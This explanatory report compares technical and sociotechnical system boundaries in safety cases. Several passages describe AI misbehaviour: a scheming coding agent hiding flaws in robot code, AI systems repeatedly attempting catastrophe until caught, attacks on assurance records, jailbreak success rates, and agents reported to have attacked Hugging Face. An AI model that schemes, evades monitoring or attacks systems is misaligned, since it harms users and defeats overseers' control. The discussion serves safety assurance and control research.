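# Where to draw the system boundary in a safety case: technical and sociotechnical views

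## What a safety case is and what its boundary decides

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, offshore platforms and military equipment, usually before a decision to build, license or operate something that could kill people. More recently, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed safety cases in *Safety cases for frontier AI* as a way for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to explain why a model is safe enough to deploy.

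Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The regulator began setting a goal instead of checking compliance with detailed rules, and the firm, which knew the plant, had to show how it met the goal. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. But the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 described how a safety case can decay into a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues also concede that industries adopt the method more because it looks sensible than because anyone has shown that it works.

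Any safety case has to state early on what the system is. The system could be a piece of software, the software together with the people who use it, or a whole public service that includes the software. Each choice requires different evidence and supports a different conclusion.

### The definition and its terms

Defence Standard 00-56, the safety rules that the UK Ministry of Defence writes into its suppliers' contracts, gives a much-cited definition of a safety case. The 2007 issue, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, describes it as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for "a given application ...". The ministry has since replaced that issue, but its current guidance for project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), keeps the definition.

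The same standard defines a hazard as a physical situation or state of a system that may lead to an accident, and an accident as an unintended event that causes harm. A hazard leads to harm only under some conditions in the system's surroundings.

The argument consists of claims, which are statements that the case's author wants the reader to accept, such as "the brakes stop the train within 400 metres". Narrower claims support broader ones, and evidence such as test results, analyses and operating records supports the narrowest. Context defines the terms of a claim, for instance which train and what load. An assumption is a statement that the argument needs to be true but does not support with evidence, for instance that the track operator keeps the rails clear of leaves.

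The ministry defines a system broadly, as any combination of elements, with defined boundaries, that people use together for a given task. The elements may include personnel and procedures as well as equipment and software, "as appropriate". That qualifier leaves open where the boundary should go. The contractor must define the system, its boundaries and its operating environment, and agree them with the Duty Holder, the ministry official responsible for managing the system's safety.

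Under the current issue of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the scope of the contract sets the boundary of the safety work, and the two parties negotiate it early in the project. One contractor may be responsible only for the risk to life that the equipment's design adds, while another may be responsible for the full risk of operating it. The boundary therefore depends partly on engineering and partly on the responsibilities each contractor has accepted.

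### A satellite that detects wildfires

Habli and colleagues describe a small system that can illustrate all of these terms. A satellite photographs a region with a multi-spectral imager (a camera that records several separate bands of light). On board is a neural network trained to detect wildfires in the images. When it detects one, the satellite sends an alert with the location to a ground station. From there the alert goes to the authorities, who can send fire crews. Running the network on the satellite avoids the delay of sending every image down for processing.

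The example has two hazards. The emergency services may miss a wildfire, which then grows before anyone fights it. Or they may receive an alert for a fire that does not exist, which ties up crews that a real fire needs. Against these hazards Habli and colleagues list four requirements:

- The service locates an active wildfire to within 200 m of its true position.
- It informs the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting.
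- It identifies 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument acquires in the area of interest.
- It raises false alerts no more often than the current alert service, FIRMS, which averages 52 a month.

In their original wording, all four requirements have "the Emergency Response Service" as their subject, and none mentions the neural network. The three-hour limit runs from the start of the fire, so it includes the wait for the satellite to pass over, the network's processing time, the transmission, and the time a person takes to read the alert and pick up a telephone. If the satellite passes over too rarely, no improvement to the network will make the service meet that requirement.

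The hazards are also defined at the level of the service. "The emergency services miss a wildfire" does not describe a state of the network. In a safety case for the network alone, the nearest hazard is "the network classifies an image of a fire as showing no fire". Whether that error leads to harm depends on things outside the network, such as whether a hiker phones in the same fire ten minutes later.

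### Separating the claim from what surrounds it

Engineers often draw their safety arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the reference for it (the SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association). The point of the notation is to make an author show each element of the argument separately, along with how the elements connect. A fragment for the wildfire alert, made up for illustration, might have these five:

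- Claim: the service identifies at least 95% of the active wildfires that the instrument acquires in the area of interest.
- Context: the area of interest is the province shown on a particular map.
- Assumption: ground staff pass on every genuine alert.
- Supporting claim: the network detects at least 95% of those wildfires.
- Evidence: the network's results on a set of satellite images in which experts have marked the fires.

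Without the context, the top claim is vague because nobody knows which fires count. Losing the assumption is worse, because the service's 95% then no longer follows from the network's 95%. Adelard, whose software engineers use to build these diagrams, describes an assumption as a supporting proposition that is not itself supported in this argument, and adds that an author may use one where another party deals with the matter. A technical model of the notation from the SCSC treats an assumption as a claim that the author has declared "assumed". It treats context differently, and context can be included just for explanation.

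In practice, context can include claims that need evidence. An author could write, as context, "trained staff handle alerts around the clock". The argument depends on this being true but offers no evidence for it, because the statement is presented as a description of the setting. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon found that the definitions of GSN's context element can be read in several ways. He warned that confidence in a system's safety may be misplaced if readers do not share an understanding of how context affects the main claim.

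### Argued for, relied on, or left out

The case's author can treat the ground staff in three ways, and each leads the reader to a different conclusion.

One option is to put the staff inside the boundary and argue that they do their job. The assumption in the fragment above then becomes a claim that needs evidence, perhaps logs from drills that record how many genuine alerts the staff passed on. The conclusion no longer needs the condition "provided that the staff do their job", which makes it more useful to anyone deciding whether to switch the service on. But it now also needs good evidence about the staff. If there were few drills and everybody knew they were coming, the claim about the staff is weak, and so is any conclusion that depends on it.

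Another option is to leave the staff in the environment and rely on them. The author states this assumption without arguing for it, so the case concludes only that the service meets its target if the staff pass on the alerts. According to ASEMS, the strength of the safety claim depends on how realistic and credible the assumptions are, and where evidence cannot replace an assumption, people with direct knowledge of the subject should review it and agree to it early. When two systems interact, the ASEMS page *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* allows the author either to record the interaction as an assumption or to argue within the case that one system is safe given a certain configuration of the other.

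A conditional conclusion is acceptable when someone else takes responsibility for the condition. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes this division of labour. The supplier of a component claims that it has certain safety properties. The manufacturer claims that the whole product is acceptably safe for its intended use, and the operating company claims that the product is acceptably safe in the specific way the company uses it. An assumption in one case then links to the case that contains the missing information.

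Developers of the most advanced AI models currently don't usually make a safety case for the model available to customers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) studies a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. It concludes that such customers would benefit from a component safety case, which is a safety case for the model that they could use in their own.

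Assumptions can also expire. Buhl and colleagues sketch an AI safety case with allowances for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and from software built around the model, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model has used up these allowances, the developer must prepare a new case. In the same sketch, an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff, and whether that person acts on the flag is the same problem as with the ground station.

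The remaining option is to leave a matter out of scope. The conclusion as worded is then just as certain, but it covers less, and a reader may not notice. The 95% requirement, for example, applies only to fires that the satellite's instrument acquires. It excludes a fire that starts and burns out between two passes, so a service could meet the requirement and still miss many of the region's fires.

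When an exclusion is declared, readers at least know to look elsewhere. The 2007 defence standard includes environmental damage in its definition of harm, but states that it does not specifically address such damage and names the policy documents that do. When nobody thought about a matter, readers get no such warning, and its omission in effect becomes an assumption that nobody wrote down or agreed to.

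In that standard, the Ministry of Defence tried to stop hazards from being overlooked in this way. A contractor that identifies a hazard outside its control doesn't have to fix it, but must record it and notify the Duty Holder. The entry stays open until the Duty Holder or the hazard's owner confirms that the risk is low enough. The contractor must also record its dependencies on other organisations in the safety case.

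### What the network has to achieve

The assumption that staff pass on every genuine alert sets their rate at 100%. A more realistic rate would change the requirement on the network. Quantitative safety arguments commonly break a target for the whole system down into a number for the machine-learning part, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) includes this step in its framework.

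Suppose that staff pass on 97% of genuine alerts. The figure is invented; Habli and colleagues give none. Suppose also that the link to the ground never fails, and that the two steps are independent, so that staff are equally likely to pass on an alert whatever kind of fire set it off. The share of fires that the service identifies is then the network's detection rate multiplied by 0.97. For the service to reach 95%, the network must detect at least

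0.95 / 0.97 ≈ 0.979,

or about 97.9% of the fires. It may miss about 21 fires in a thousand, where a reader who took the 95% as a target for the network would have allowed it 50. A network that detects exactly 95% gives a service that identifies only about 92%. And if staff passed on fewer than 95% of genuine alerts, even a perfect network could not meet the requirement.

The assumption that the network and staff are independent is the weakest part of this argument. The extra fires that a better network detects are likely to be faint, and a tired member of staff may dismiss a faint smudge in an image. In that case the 97%, which might come from drills with large and obvious fires, would not hold for the new alerts, and the network would need to do better than 97.9%. Barrett and colleagues accept that safety arguments always contain simplifications, but they ask for a demonstration that each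 one is "true enough" for the decision at hand. Testing the network alone cannot show that the independence assumption meets this standard.

People can also make the network's task easier. If staff check alerts against other sources before passing them on, the network can raise more than 52 false alerts a month while the service stays under the limit. Habli and colleagues similarly say that, in aircraft, a monitor that constrains an AI component's output can make the requirements on the AI model less demanding. But staff who throw out false alerts will sometimes throw out real ones, so checking makes the false-alert requirement easier to meet and the missed-fire requirement harder. Only someone who considers the staff as well as the network can see this trade-off.

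### Four places to draw the line

Writers on AI safety cases draw the system boundary in roughly four places. The table applies each one to the wildfire alert. Habli and colleagues don't mention regulators, budgets or residents in their example, so those entries are this report's additions.

| Boundary | What it takes in | What the case still relies on or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Imager, neural network, other onboard software, data link, ground-station equipment | Staff pass on alerts; the authorities send crews |
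| Deployment | Also the ground staff, the authorities' dispatch procedures, the fire crews, and the organisations that build and run the service | The budget covers a night shift; the rules for alert services are sound |
| Control-structure | Also the ministry that sets the budget, the regulator that writes the rules, and the legislators behind both | Which residents the service protects well and which badly |
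| Societal | Also residents, landowners and others whom fires or false alerts affect, and effects that appear only when many regions depend on the service | Weather, terrain and other natural conditions |

The boundary of a real safety case may not match any one of these exactly. The four published requirements cover more than the technology, since somebody has to get the alert to the emergency services. But they stop once the emergency services know about the fire, so none covers whether a crew then reaches it in time.

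Each time the boundary moves outward, the author has to argue for some of what was previously assumed. For example, the budget for the night shift doesn't appear under the technical boundary. Under the deployment boundary, it is an assumption behind the claim about the staff. Under the control-structure boundary, the author has to show that somebody monitors staffing and can correct it.

The control-structure boundary and the societal boundary are easy to confuse because both extend far beyond the ground station, but they include people for different reasons. The control-structure boundary includes anyone who constrains the system's behaviour, meaning anyone whose decisions can change what the service does. This idea comes from STAMP, Nancy Leveson's accident model, which treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints through control and feedback. A regulator who sets the limit on false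 alerts is inside this boundary, even if they work hundreds of kilometres from the nearest forest.

The societal boundary includes people because the outcome affects them. A family whose house stands in the path of a fire may have no say over the satellite, the staff or the rules, so an author who looks only for controllers will miss them. Suppose the network detects fires well in dense forest and badly in scrub. The service could meet its 95% target overall, with every controller doing the job correctly, while households in the scrub bear most of the remaining risk. The author therefore needs a claim about how benefits and risks are distributed among different people, which Habli and colleagues include in the ethical part of their argument. Some people are both affected by the system and help to control it, such as fire crews, who are endangered by late alerts and whose reports of false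 alarms may lead the operator to retune the network.

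## The case for stopping at the technical system

A safety case that stops at the technical system covers the behaviour of hardware and software, and treats the people who use, manage or regulate them as part of the environment. The main reason for stopping there is control. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) describes the usual practice in safety assurance, which is to put the parts of the world that designers control inside the boundary and leave the rest outside. Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, warns that designers who draw the boundary too small never deal with some of the risks they are responsible for, while those who draw it too big have to answer for risks they can do nothing about.

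### What the author can change and test

Suppose a company sells a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot. If the filter lets too many through, the company's engineers can retrain it and repeat the test within days. They can't do the same with a customer's night-shift staff, let alone a legislature.

Claims about the filter can also turn out false in a way that everyone recognises. "The filter blocks at least 99% of the requests in this test set" is false if the filter lets through 2 in 100, and anyone with the filter and the test set can check this. "The customer has a healthy safety culture" is much harder to refute, because its author can explain away almost any single observation. But this advantage depends on the claim's wording as well as the boundary, since "The model is trustworthy" is a claim about software and is no easier to refute than the one about culture.

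The narrow boundary also makes clear who must act when something goes wrong. If the filter fails under the conditions its supplier stated, the supplier must fix it. A single claim covering the filter, the customer's moderators and the regulator would require the supplier's engineers to vouch for moderators they had never met, and after a failure the parties would argue about whose part was at fault.

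Stopping at the technical system also makes a safety case reusable. A supplier can test a filter once for a hundred customers, but if the safety case included each customer's staff, the supplier would need a hundred cases and would have to revise one whenever a customer reorganised.

These are good reasons for a supplier to leave its customers and their regulators outside the boundary, but weaker reasons to leave out its own organisation. An AI developer hires the people who review suspicious conversations, writes their instructions and decides who gets access to the model. It controls all of this, so all of it belongs inside the boundary under the practice Long describes.

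### How a conditional guarantee works

People outside the boundary can still make the system dangerous, so a technical case guarantees the system's behaviour only under stated conditions. Whoever builds the system into a larger one must show that those conditions are met.

The conditions differ from place to place. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare a humanoid robot in a care home, where it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, with the same robot in a factory, where the people at risk are likely to be maintenance staff. Imagine a supplier that makes the controller limiting how hard such a robot can press against a person. The argument for using it in a care home would go like this:

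1. The supplier states the behaviour: the contact force stays below a given limit.
2. It states the conditions: the robot carries no more than 5 kg, and somebody recalibrates the force sensors every month.
3. It tests the controller under those conditions, including at their extremes, and presents the results as evidence that the force stays below the limit if the conditions hold.
4. The integrator, which is the company that builds the controller into a robot for care homes, takes over each condition as a claim of its own and looks for evidence, such as calibration records or a gripper too weak to lift more than 5 kg.
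5. If the integrator can't support a condition, it changes the design, restricts the use, or passes the condition on to the care home, which then has to support it.

The supplier has shown that the force stays below the limit if the conditions hold. The integrator and the care home have shown that the conditions hold. Together they can conclude that the force stays below the limit, without the supplier having to assess the care home's staff.

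In practice neither part is certain, so the probabilities matter. Let H be the event that the force exceeds the limit during a shift, and A the event that the conditions hold throughout that shift. Then

P(H) = P(H | A) P(A) + P(H | not A) P(not A) ≤ P(H | A) + P(not A).

As a hypothetical example, suppose the supplier shows that the controller exceeds the limit in 1 shift in 10,000 when the conditions hold, and the conditions fail in 1 shift in 100. The chance of excessive force is then at most 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, or about 1% per shift. A controller ten times as reliable would only reduce this to 0.01001. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from failures of the conditions, which the supplier's case doesn't cover. The true figure may be lower, since the controller may cope with a slightly heavy load, but the integrator can't claim this unless somebody has tested the controller outside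 those conditions.

The car industry has a formal version of this arrangement. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, allows a "safety element out of context", a part that engineers analyse without reference to a particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor. A manufacturer might fit one motor per wheel, or one on the back axle and one for each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors. The same fault can have different effects in each layout. A motor that cuts out on one wheel may pull the car to one side, while one that cuts out on an axle may just slow it down. They report that analysing every possible layout is more complex than analysing one actual design.

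The supplier could guarantee the motor for only two layouts. That would make the analysis manageable, but fewer manufacturers could use the motor. Developers of general-purpose AI models face a harder version of this choice, because their customers may use the model for almost anything.

### Where frontier AI authors draw the line

Buhl and colleagues separate the system from the organisation by giving each its own document. A safety case assesses one AI system. A safety framework is a developer's policy for managing the risks of all its frontier systems, and typically sets out which capabilities would call for extra precautions. A developer can use its framework in a safety case, but it must show that it followed the framework and argue that doing so keeps the risk acceptable, for example that a model below the capability thresholds is safe enough to release as planned.

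However, the safety objective in their illustrative case covers more than software. They count a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Anyone with a free online account can use this imaginary model, so whether it meets the objective depends partly on what its users attempt and who stops them. The developer needs either assumptions about those people or an argument that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm (an inability argument).

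*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) draws the boundary beyond the technical system, around an "AI macrosystem" that includes AI models, other software, humans and governance procedures. Its example is OpenAI's collection of millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the protocols for changing the scope of the deployment. Users, online services and physical infrastructure are outside the macrosystem, in what the paper calls the deployment setting. This is a deployment boundary, but it includes only the developer's side of the deployment.

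They also ask developers to support claims about things other than the AI's behaviour. A developer might claim that outsiders won't steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or that companies permitted to train the model further will follow the terms of service. Outside auditors could test the theft claim by trying to break through the developer's security.

One of their calculations shows how much can depend on the developer's managers. Suppose an AI system makes repeated attempts to cause a catastrophe, and the developer withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one attempt. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches any. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the same chance of getting caught, independently of the others, the probability of catastrophe is

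P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

Suppose, using invented figures, that each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and gets caught 19% of the time. The formula gives 0.01 / 0.20, so the risk never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are. If managers ignore the alarms and keep the systems running, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 18% for 20 attempts and 63% for 100. The software is identical in both scenarios, so a developer that stopped at the technical boundary would have to list "management withdraws the systems after the first alarm" as an assumption. Clymer and colleagues add that real attempts wouldn't be independent, since an AI system could learn from attempts that nobody noticed.

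McDermid and colleagues trace the disagreement to two traditions. "Downstream" safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product where people use it. Developers of frontier models mostly practise "upstream" safety. They test general capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could evade human control, with less attention to any particular use. McDermid and colleagues think these tests resemble the analysis of a safety element out of context.

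The two traditions can interpret the same test result differently. In some upstream tests, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules succeed tens of percent of the time. That looks hopeless to downstream engineers, who may have to show less than one unsafe failure in a million hours. But McDermid and colleagues point out that whether the risk is acceptable depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks largely lack. A model that writes insults when provoked is a nuisance in a chat window, but might be no problem in a program that passes on only its arithmetic.

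One proposal is to connect the technical and sociotechnical views in a modular safety case, with separate arguments for ethics, the whole AI system, models built for one purpose and general-purpose models. The argument for a purpose-built model is meant to show that the model meets the safety requirements allocated to it, on the explicit assumption that the engineers responsible for the whole system have identified those requirements. If they missed one, the model can pass every test and still be unsafe in use.

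A general-purpose model makes this harder, because its developer usually finishes it before most customers have designed their systems and worked out what those systems need from the model. McDermid and colleagues suggest taking the general ways such models go wrong and asking how each could appear in a particular use. For instance, models often do badly on data unlike their training data, so a carmaker could ask whether the change from French to German road signs would lead its self-driving car onto an unsafe path. They describe this as a matter for research, so integrators can't yet rely on it as an established method.

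OpenAI has applied safety cases to an earlier stage, before there is a product to integrate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case. Its initial guidelines fall under three headings: technical safeguards, operational guidelines, and investigations of incidents in which models acted against their developers' intentions.

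The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment inside and outside the company. But they cover some of the developer's working practices, such as manually reviewing training data and keeping records that nobody can alter. They also recommend live monitoring that alerts an on-call staff member and automatically pauses the training run. The automatic pause makes it easier to argue for stopping at the technical system, because the run's safety no longer depends on how quickly the staff member responds.

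By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company evaluates models and safeguards together at each stage. An internal advisory group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These bodies judge the evidence, but the document describes no requirement for the company to provide evidence that they judge it well.

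### RobotCorp and the missing component safety case

RobotCorp, the fictional robotics company that Barrett and colleagues studied, is an integrator. An AI coding agent would write code for its robots, which work alongside people. The study examines the risk of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. A scheming agent could put a flaw in a robot's software that later injures someone.

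RobotCorp's safety argument covers the agent, the setting where it works and the oversight of its code. RobotCorp didn't train the underlying model, so it depends on the developer for the model's properties. Barrett and colleagues chose scheming partly because Google DeepMind had already published a safety argument about it, which could serve as a component safety case.

Even with such an argument to start from, RobotCorp has plenty left to show. While developing the case, the team withdrew a justification for the oversight that it had inherited. It also raised three challenges to the claim that the company could shut the agent down in time:

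- Time passes between detecting a problem and responding to it.
- The agent's capabilities may grow during the period that the claim covers.
- Some of the agent's code may already be in products that customers have received.

The last of these is the most awkward, because switching off the agent doesn't stop a robot that is already running the agent's code in somebody's factory. RobotCorp knows how quickly its staff respond and where its robots are, but the model's developer doesn't and couldn't find out by testing the model.

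RobotCorp could use a component safety case from the model's developer in a control argument, which is an argument that the measures around an AI system prevent harm even if the system tries to cause it. For the component safety case to be useful, the developer would need to state which version of the model it covers, what they tested, under what conditions the results hold and what would invalidate them. Frontier developers don't supply such cases, so RobotCorp must test the model from the outside or assume the worst about it.

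This is a practical problem for anyone who defends the technical boundary on the ground that others can reuse a well-specified part, because the defence works only if the supplier hands over the specification. The evidence comes from a single invented company, so it can't show how many real customers need a component safety case or how they would use one. But it does show where an integrator's argument can't be completed without the supplier's part.

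### When an assumption turns out to be false

The most serious objection to conditional guarantees is that they can stop applying without any visible change in the safety case. Suppose the care home stops recalibrating its robot's sensors. The supplier's statement, "if the conditions hold, the force stays below the limit", is still true, and the supplier's test results and diagrams are still accurate, but the guarantee no longer covers that robot. A manager who remembers the conclusion but has forgotten the condition may trust the robot more than if there had been no safety case. Buhl and colleagues note that critics have long accused safety cases of creating a false sense of assurance.

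Defenders of the technical boundary can point out that assumptions about technology fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors its frontier models in most settings where its staff or customers use them. Including more people in the system boundary would not by itself have strengthened the sandbox.

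Their main reply is that the author can do more than record an assumption. The author can also name an owner for it, decide how anyone would notice that it had failed, and specify what happens then. In the care home, the maintenance manager could own the calibration schedule, and the controller could block operation if the last calibration was more than a month ago. If this check catches nine lapses in ten, and the robot works outside its conditions only because of missed calibrations, the share of shifts in which it does so falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The bound on the risk drops from about 1% to about 0.11%, a much larger reduction than the supplier achieved by making the controller ten times as reliable.

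Clymer and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. Auditors would continuously check whether a safety case still held and revoke the certification if new evidence invalidated the case. Each case would cover a limited period, and the developer would need a reassessment to extend that period.

Software can check some assumptions, such as a date, a load or a model's version number, but it can't easily check that RobotCorp's engineers read the agent's code carefully instead of just clicking "approve". The supplier also can't monitor an assumption that nobody wrote down. The checks may also become a target. Barrett and colleagues found that attacks on assurance infrastructure can lead to harm, which is one reason to keep records that an agent can't alter.

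Naming an owner also does little if the owner has no time, money or authority to act. A supplier can name the care home's maintenance manager in its safety case, but it can't give that manager a budget for calibration. The integrator could put the duty into a contract and ask for monthly records. Somebody would then have to judge whether the records are honest and whether the care home would take a robot out of service when short of staff. They would need evidence about the care home as an organisation to do that.

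## The case for including operators and organisations

A deployment boundary includes operators and organisations as well as the technology. The argument for it is that harm depends on how people actually run the technology, which may differ from what its designers assumed. If a care home skips calibrating its robots when it is short of staff, the safety case can't just list calibration as an assumption. It has to show either that the care home calibrates the robots or that residents stay safe when it doesn't.

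### How the four BIG modules fit together

Habli and colleagues built their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument on this view. In it, they weigh safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy, link social and ethical claims to technical ones, and start from established safety practice, such as identifying hazards and deriving requirements from them. Its four modules are separate arguments that can draw on one another.

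The ethics module is at the top. It applies four principles from medical ethics (do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just), and its main claim is that benefits and risks fall fairly on the people affected. These principles also affect engineering decisions. In one example, a robot helps people with limited movement get dressed at home while a remote support team monitors whether it is working properly. Privacy is a reason to show the team as little as possible, but the team has to see enough to notice a fault. If the decision in the ethics module is to share the robot's joint positions but no camera images, the system module has to show that the team can spot a dangerous fault without those images.

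Respect for autonomy affects safety directly, because many AI systems rely on a person to catch their mistakes. Habli and colleagues point out that people can't oversee an AI if their organisation's culture makes them afraid to disagree with it. A hospital that wants to count a nurse's check as a safeguard therefore needs a claim in its safety case about what happens to nurses who overrule the AI.

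One or more system modules sit below the ethics module. An AI navigation service for aircraft, for example, might need one for its ground equipment and another for the equipment on board. Each system module draws on arguments about the AI models inside the system. A purpose-specific module contains the arguments for a model trained for one job, while a general-purpose module covers a model, such as a large language model, that its developer built without a particular system in mind.

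A model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how a clinical hazard becomes a requirement on a purpose-specific model. Doctors treat sepsis partly with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change in dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure, or an irregular heartbeat. Researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning and checked its recommendations for this hazard. In 35% of cases, it recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute between consecutive doses. Clinicians treating the same patients had made changes that large in 3% of cases.

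The researchers then changed the information that the model received and added a penalty to the cost that training minimises:

λ × max(|ΔV| − 0.75, 0)

Here ΔV is the change in the recommended dose since the previous step, and λ sets how heavily training penalises large changes. The penalty is zero for a change of 0.5 and 0.5λ for a change of 1.25. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8% of cases.

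That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate. The comparison also used past cases, so it can't show whether a doctor would follow a bad recommendation. A hospital might respond in the system module, for instance by requiring a second doctor to confirm any large change. This only works if a second doctor is available at all hours, so the safety case now needs a claim about staffing to address a shortcoming in the model.

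For each of the model's capabilities, the general-purpose module contains an argument that either the capability can't cause an unacceptable outcome or controls reduce the risk enough. A purpose-specific module can build on this with the argument for a particular use, such as a hospital setting up a language model to look up answers in its own treatment guidelines.

The BIG argument is a template. The examples illustrate separate links in it, and none applies all four modules to a single AI system. Habli and colleagues call for case studies of actual AI systems and admit that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements.

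### Inside and outside the defined context

The system module's top claim is that the AI system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two narrower claims support it, one that the system is safe within its defined operating context and the other that it remains safe outside that context.

The author therefore has to describe the context first. For a passenger ferry that steers itself, it might include the route, the weather, the other traffic and the number of crew on board. Habli and colleagues mention staffing on such a ferry because it affects how well people can support the AI. The argument for safety within the context then has four steps:

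1. Identify the hazardous scenarios, such as a small boat crossing the ferry's path at dusk.
2. Derive safety requirements and limits on operation that deal with them. Together these form what the paper calls the Safe Operating Concept.
3. Break the requirements down into more detailed ones for the parts of the system.
4. Provide evidence that the design and the finished system meet them.

A separate confidence argument gives reasons to believe the list of scenarios is complete. It covers how the team came up with the scenarios, who reviewed them and how the list gets updated. Completeness matters because a scenario missing from step 1 never leads to a requirement.

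A supplier's conditional guarantee doesn't include the claim about safety outside the context. Suppose the ferry's context excludes thick fog, and fog comes down halfway across. The guarantee no longer applies, but the passengers are still on board, so the operator has to show that the ferry detects the fog and responds safely, such as by slowing down and handing control to the crew.

The robot in the care home shows how much this can matter. The original bound of about 1% per shift assumed the worst about every shift in which the conditions failed. Suppose new tests show that the robot exceeds the force limit in at most 1 in 20 of those shifts. The bound becomes

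0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0006,

or 0.06% per shift. The care home is no better at calibrating its sensors, but its safety case now includes evidence about what happens when it doesn't.

Such evidence can be hard to get for AI. A common design in aviation uses a monitor that switches from the AI component to a simpler conventional one when performance drops. But a monitor often can't measure how well an image classifier is performing, because it has no correct answer to compare with the classifier's output. If the ferry's classifier starts mistaking boats for waves, a crew member may have to notice. A crew that has watched the classifier get it right for months may have stopped looking, so the system module also has to address overreliance on AI. It has to address underreliance too, since a crew that ignores every warning gets no benefit from the system.

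### Nurses who act before the prescription

Even a careful description of the context can be wrong about how people work. Safety researchers distinguish between "work as imagined", the work as managers, designers and written procedures describe it, and "work as done", what people actually do. A safety case that bases its description of the operators on the manual covers only work as imagined.

Habli and colleagues use the example of nurses giving drugs by intravenous drip in an intensive care unit. The standard procedure says that a nurse should always have a written prescription first, so that the patient gets the right drug in the right way. In practice nurses sometimes start without one. A patient may need the drug immediately, or a busy doctor may tell the nurse to go ahead and promise to write the prescription later. Some of this variation may be justified, because it lets staff deliver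 care despite competing demands.

The example comes from a study that modelled the work with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to understand current practice before automating any of it. A FRAM analyst maps the activities that make up a job, how they depend on one another and how each varies from day to day.

Suppose the hospital buys an AI tool that won't allow an infusion until a prescription is in the electronic system. The tool might enforce this rule in every test, which would count as a success in a technical safety case. On the ward, it would also stop a nurse from giving an infusion to a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing while the doctor is busy with somebody else.

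Whether the tool makes patients safer depends on why nurses start infusions before there is a prescription. Suppose, with invented figures, that they do this 50 times a month, and that 1% of these infusions harm a patient through an error that a written prescription would have prevented. Blocking all 50 would prevent 0.5 harms a month on average. Suppose also that 10 of the 50 are emergencies, and that delay harms the patient in one emergency out of five. The tool would then cause 2 harms a month, four times as many as it prevents. If only 1 of the 50 were an emergency, the tool would cause 0.2 harms a month and prevent more than it caused. The two harms are equal at 2.5 emergencies a month, and the hospital can't find out by testing the tool whether the ward has more or fewer than that.

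The hospital needs a safety case with a wider boundary, even if the supplier's can stay as it is. Someone who prefers the technical boundary could argue that the tool met the hospital's requirement, and that the requirement was wrong and the hospital should correct it. This is a fair defence of the supplier, but somebody would still have to study how the nurses work and make an argument about it.

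The hospital could add an emergency override that lets a nurse start the infusion and prompts the doctor to write a prescription within the hour. This preserves the adjustment, but staff might begin to use the override whenever they are busy, and the rule would protect hardly anyone. The hospital would have to keep checking how often nurses use it and why. It would also have to react carefully, because nurses who get into trouble for using the override may hesitate in a real emergency.

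### What air traffic rules require

Air traffic management already includes people and procedures in its safety arguments. European Union Regulation 2017/373, which covers air traffic service providers, defines the "functional system" as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment, including hardware and software. A new procedure for controllers is therefore a change to the system, just as a new radar is.

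Before an air traffic service provider makes such a change, it has to carry out a safety assessment that covers:

- the equipment, procedures and human elements that change
- how these interact with the rest of the system and with the context in which they operate
- the whole life of the change, including the move into service
- planned degraded modes, meaning the ways in which the service will carry on when part of it is unavailable

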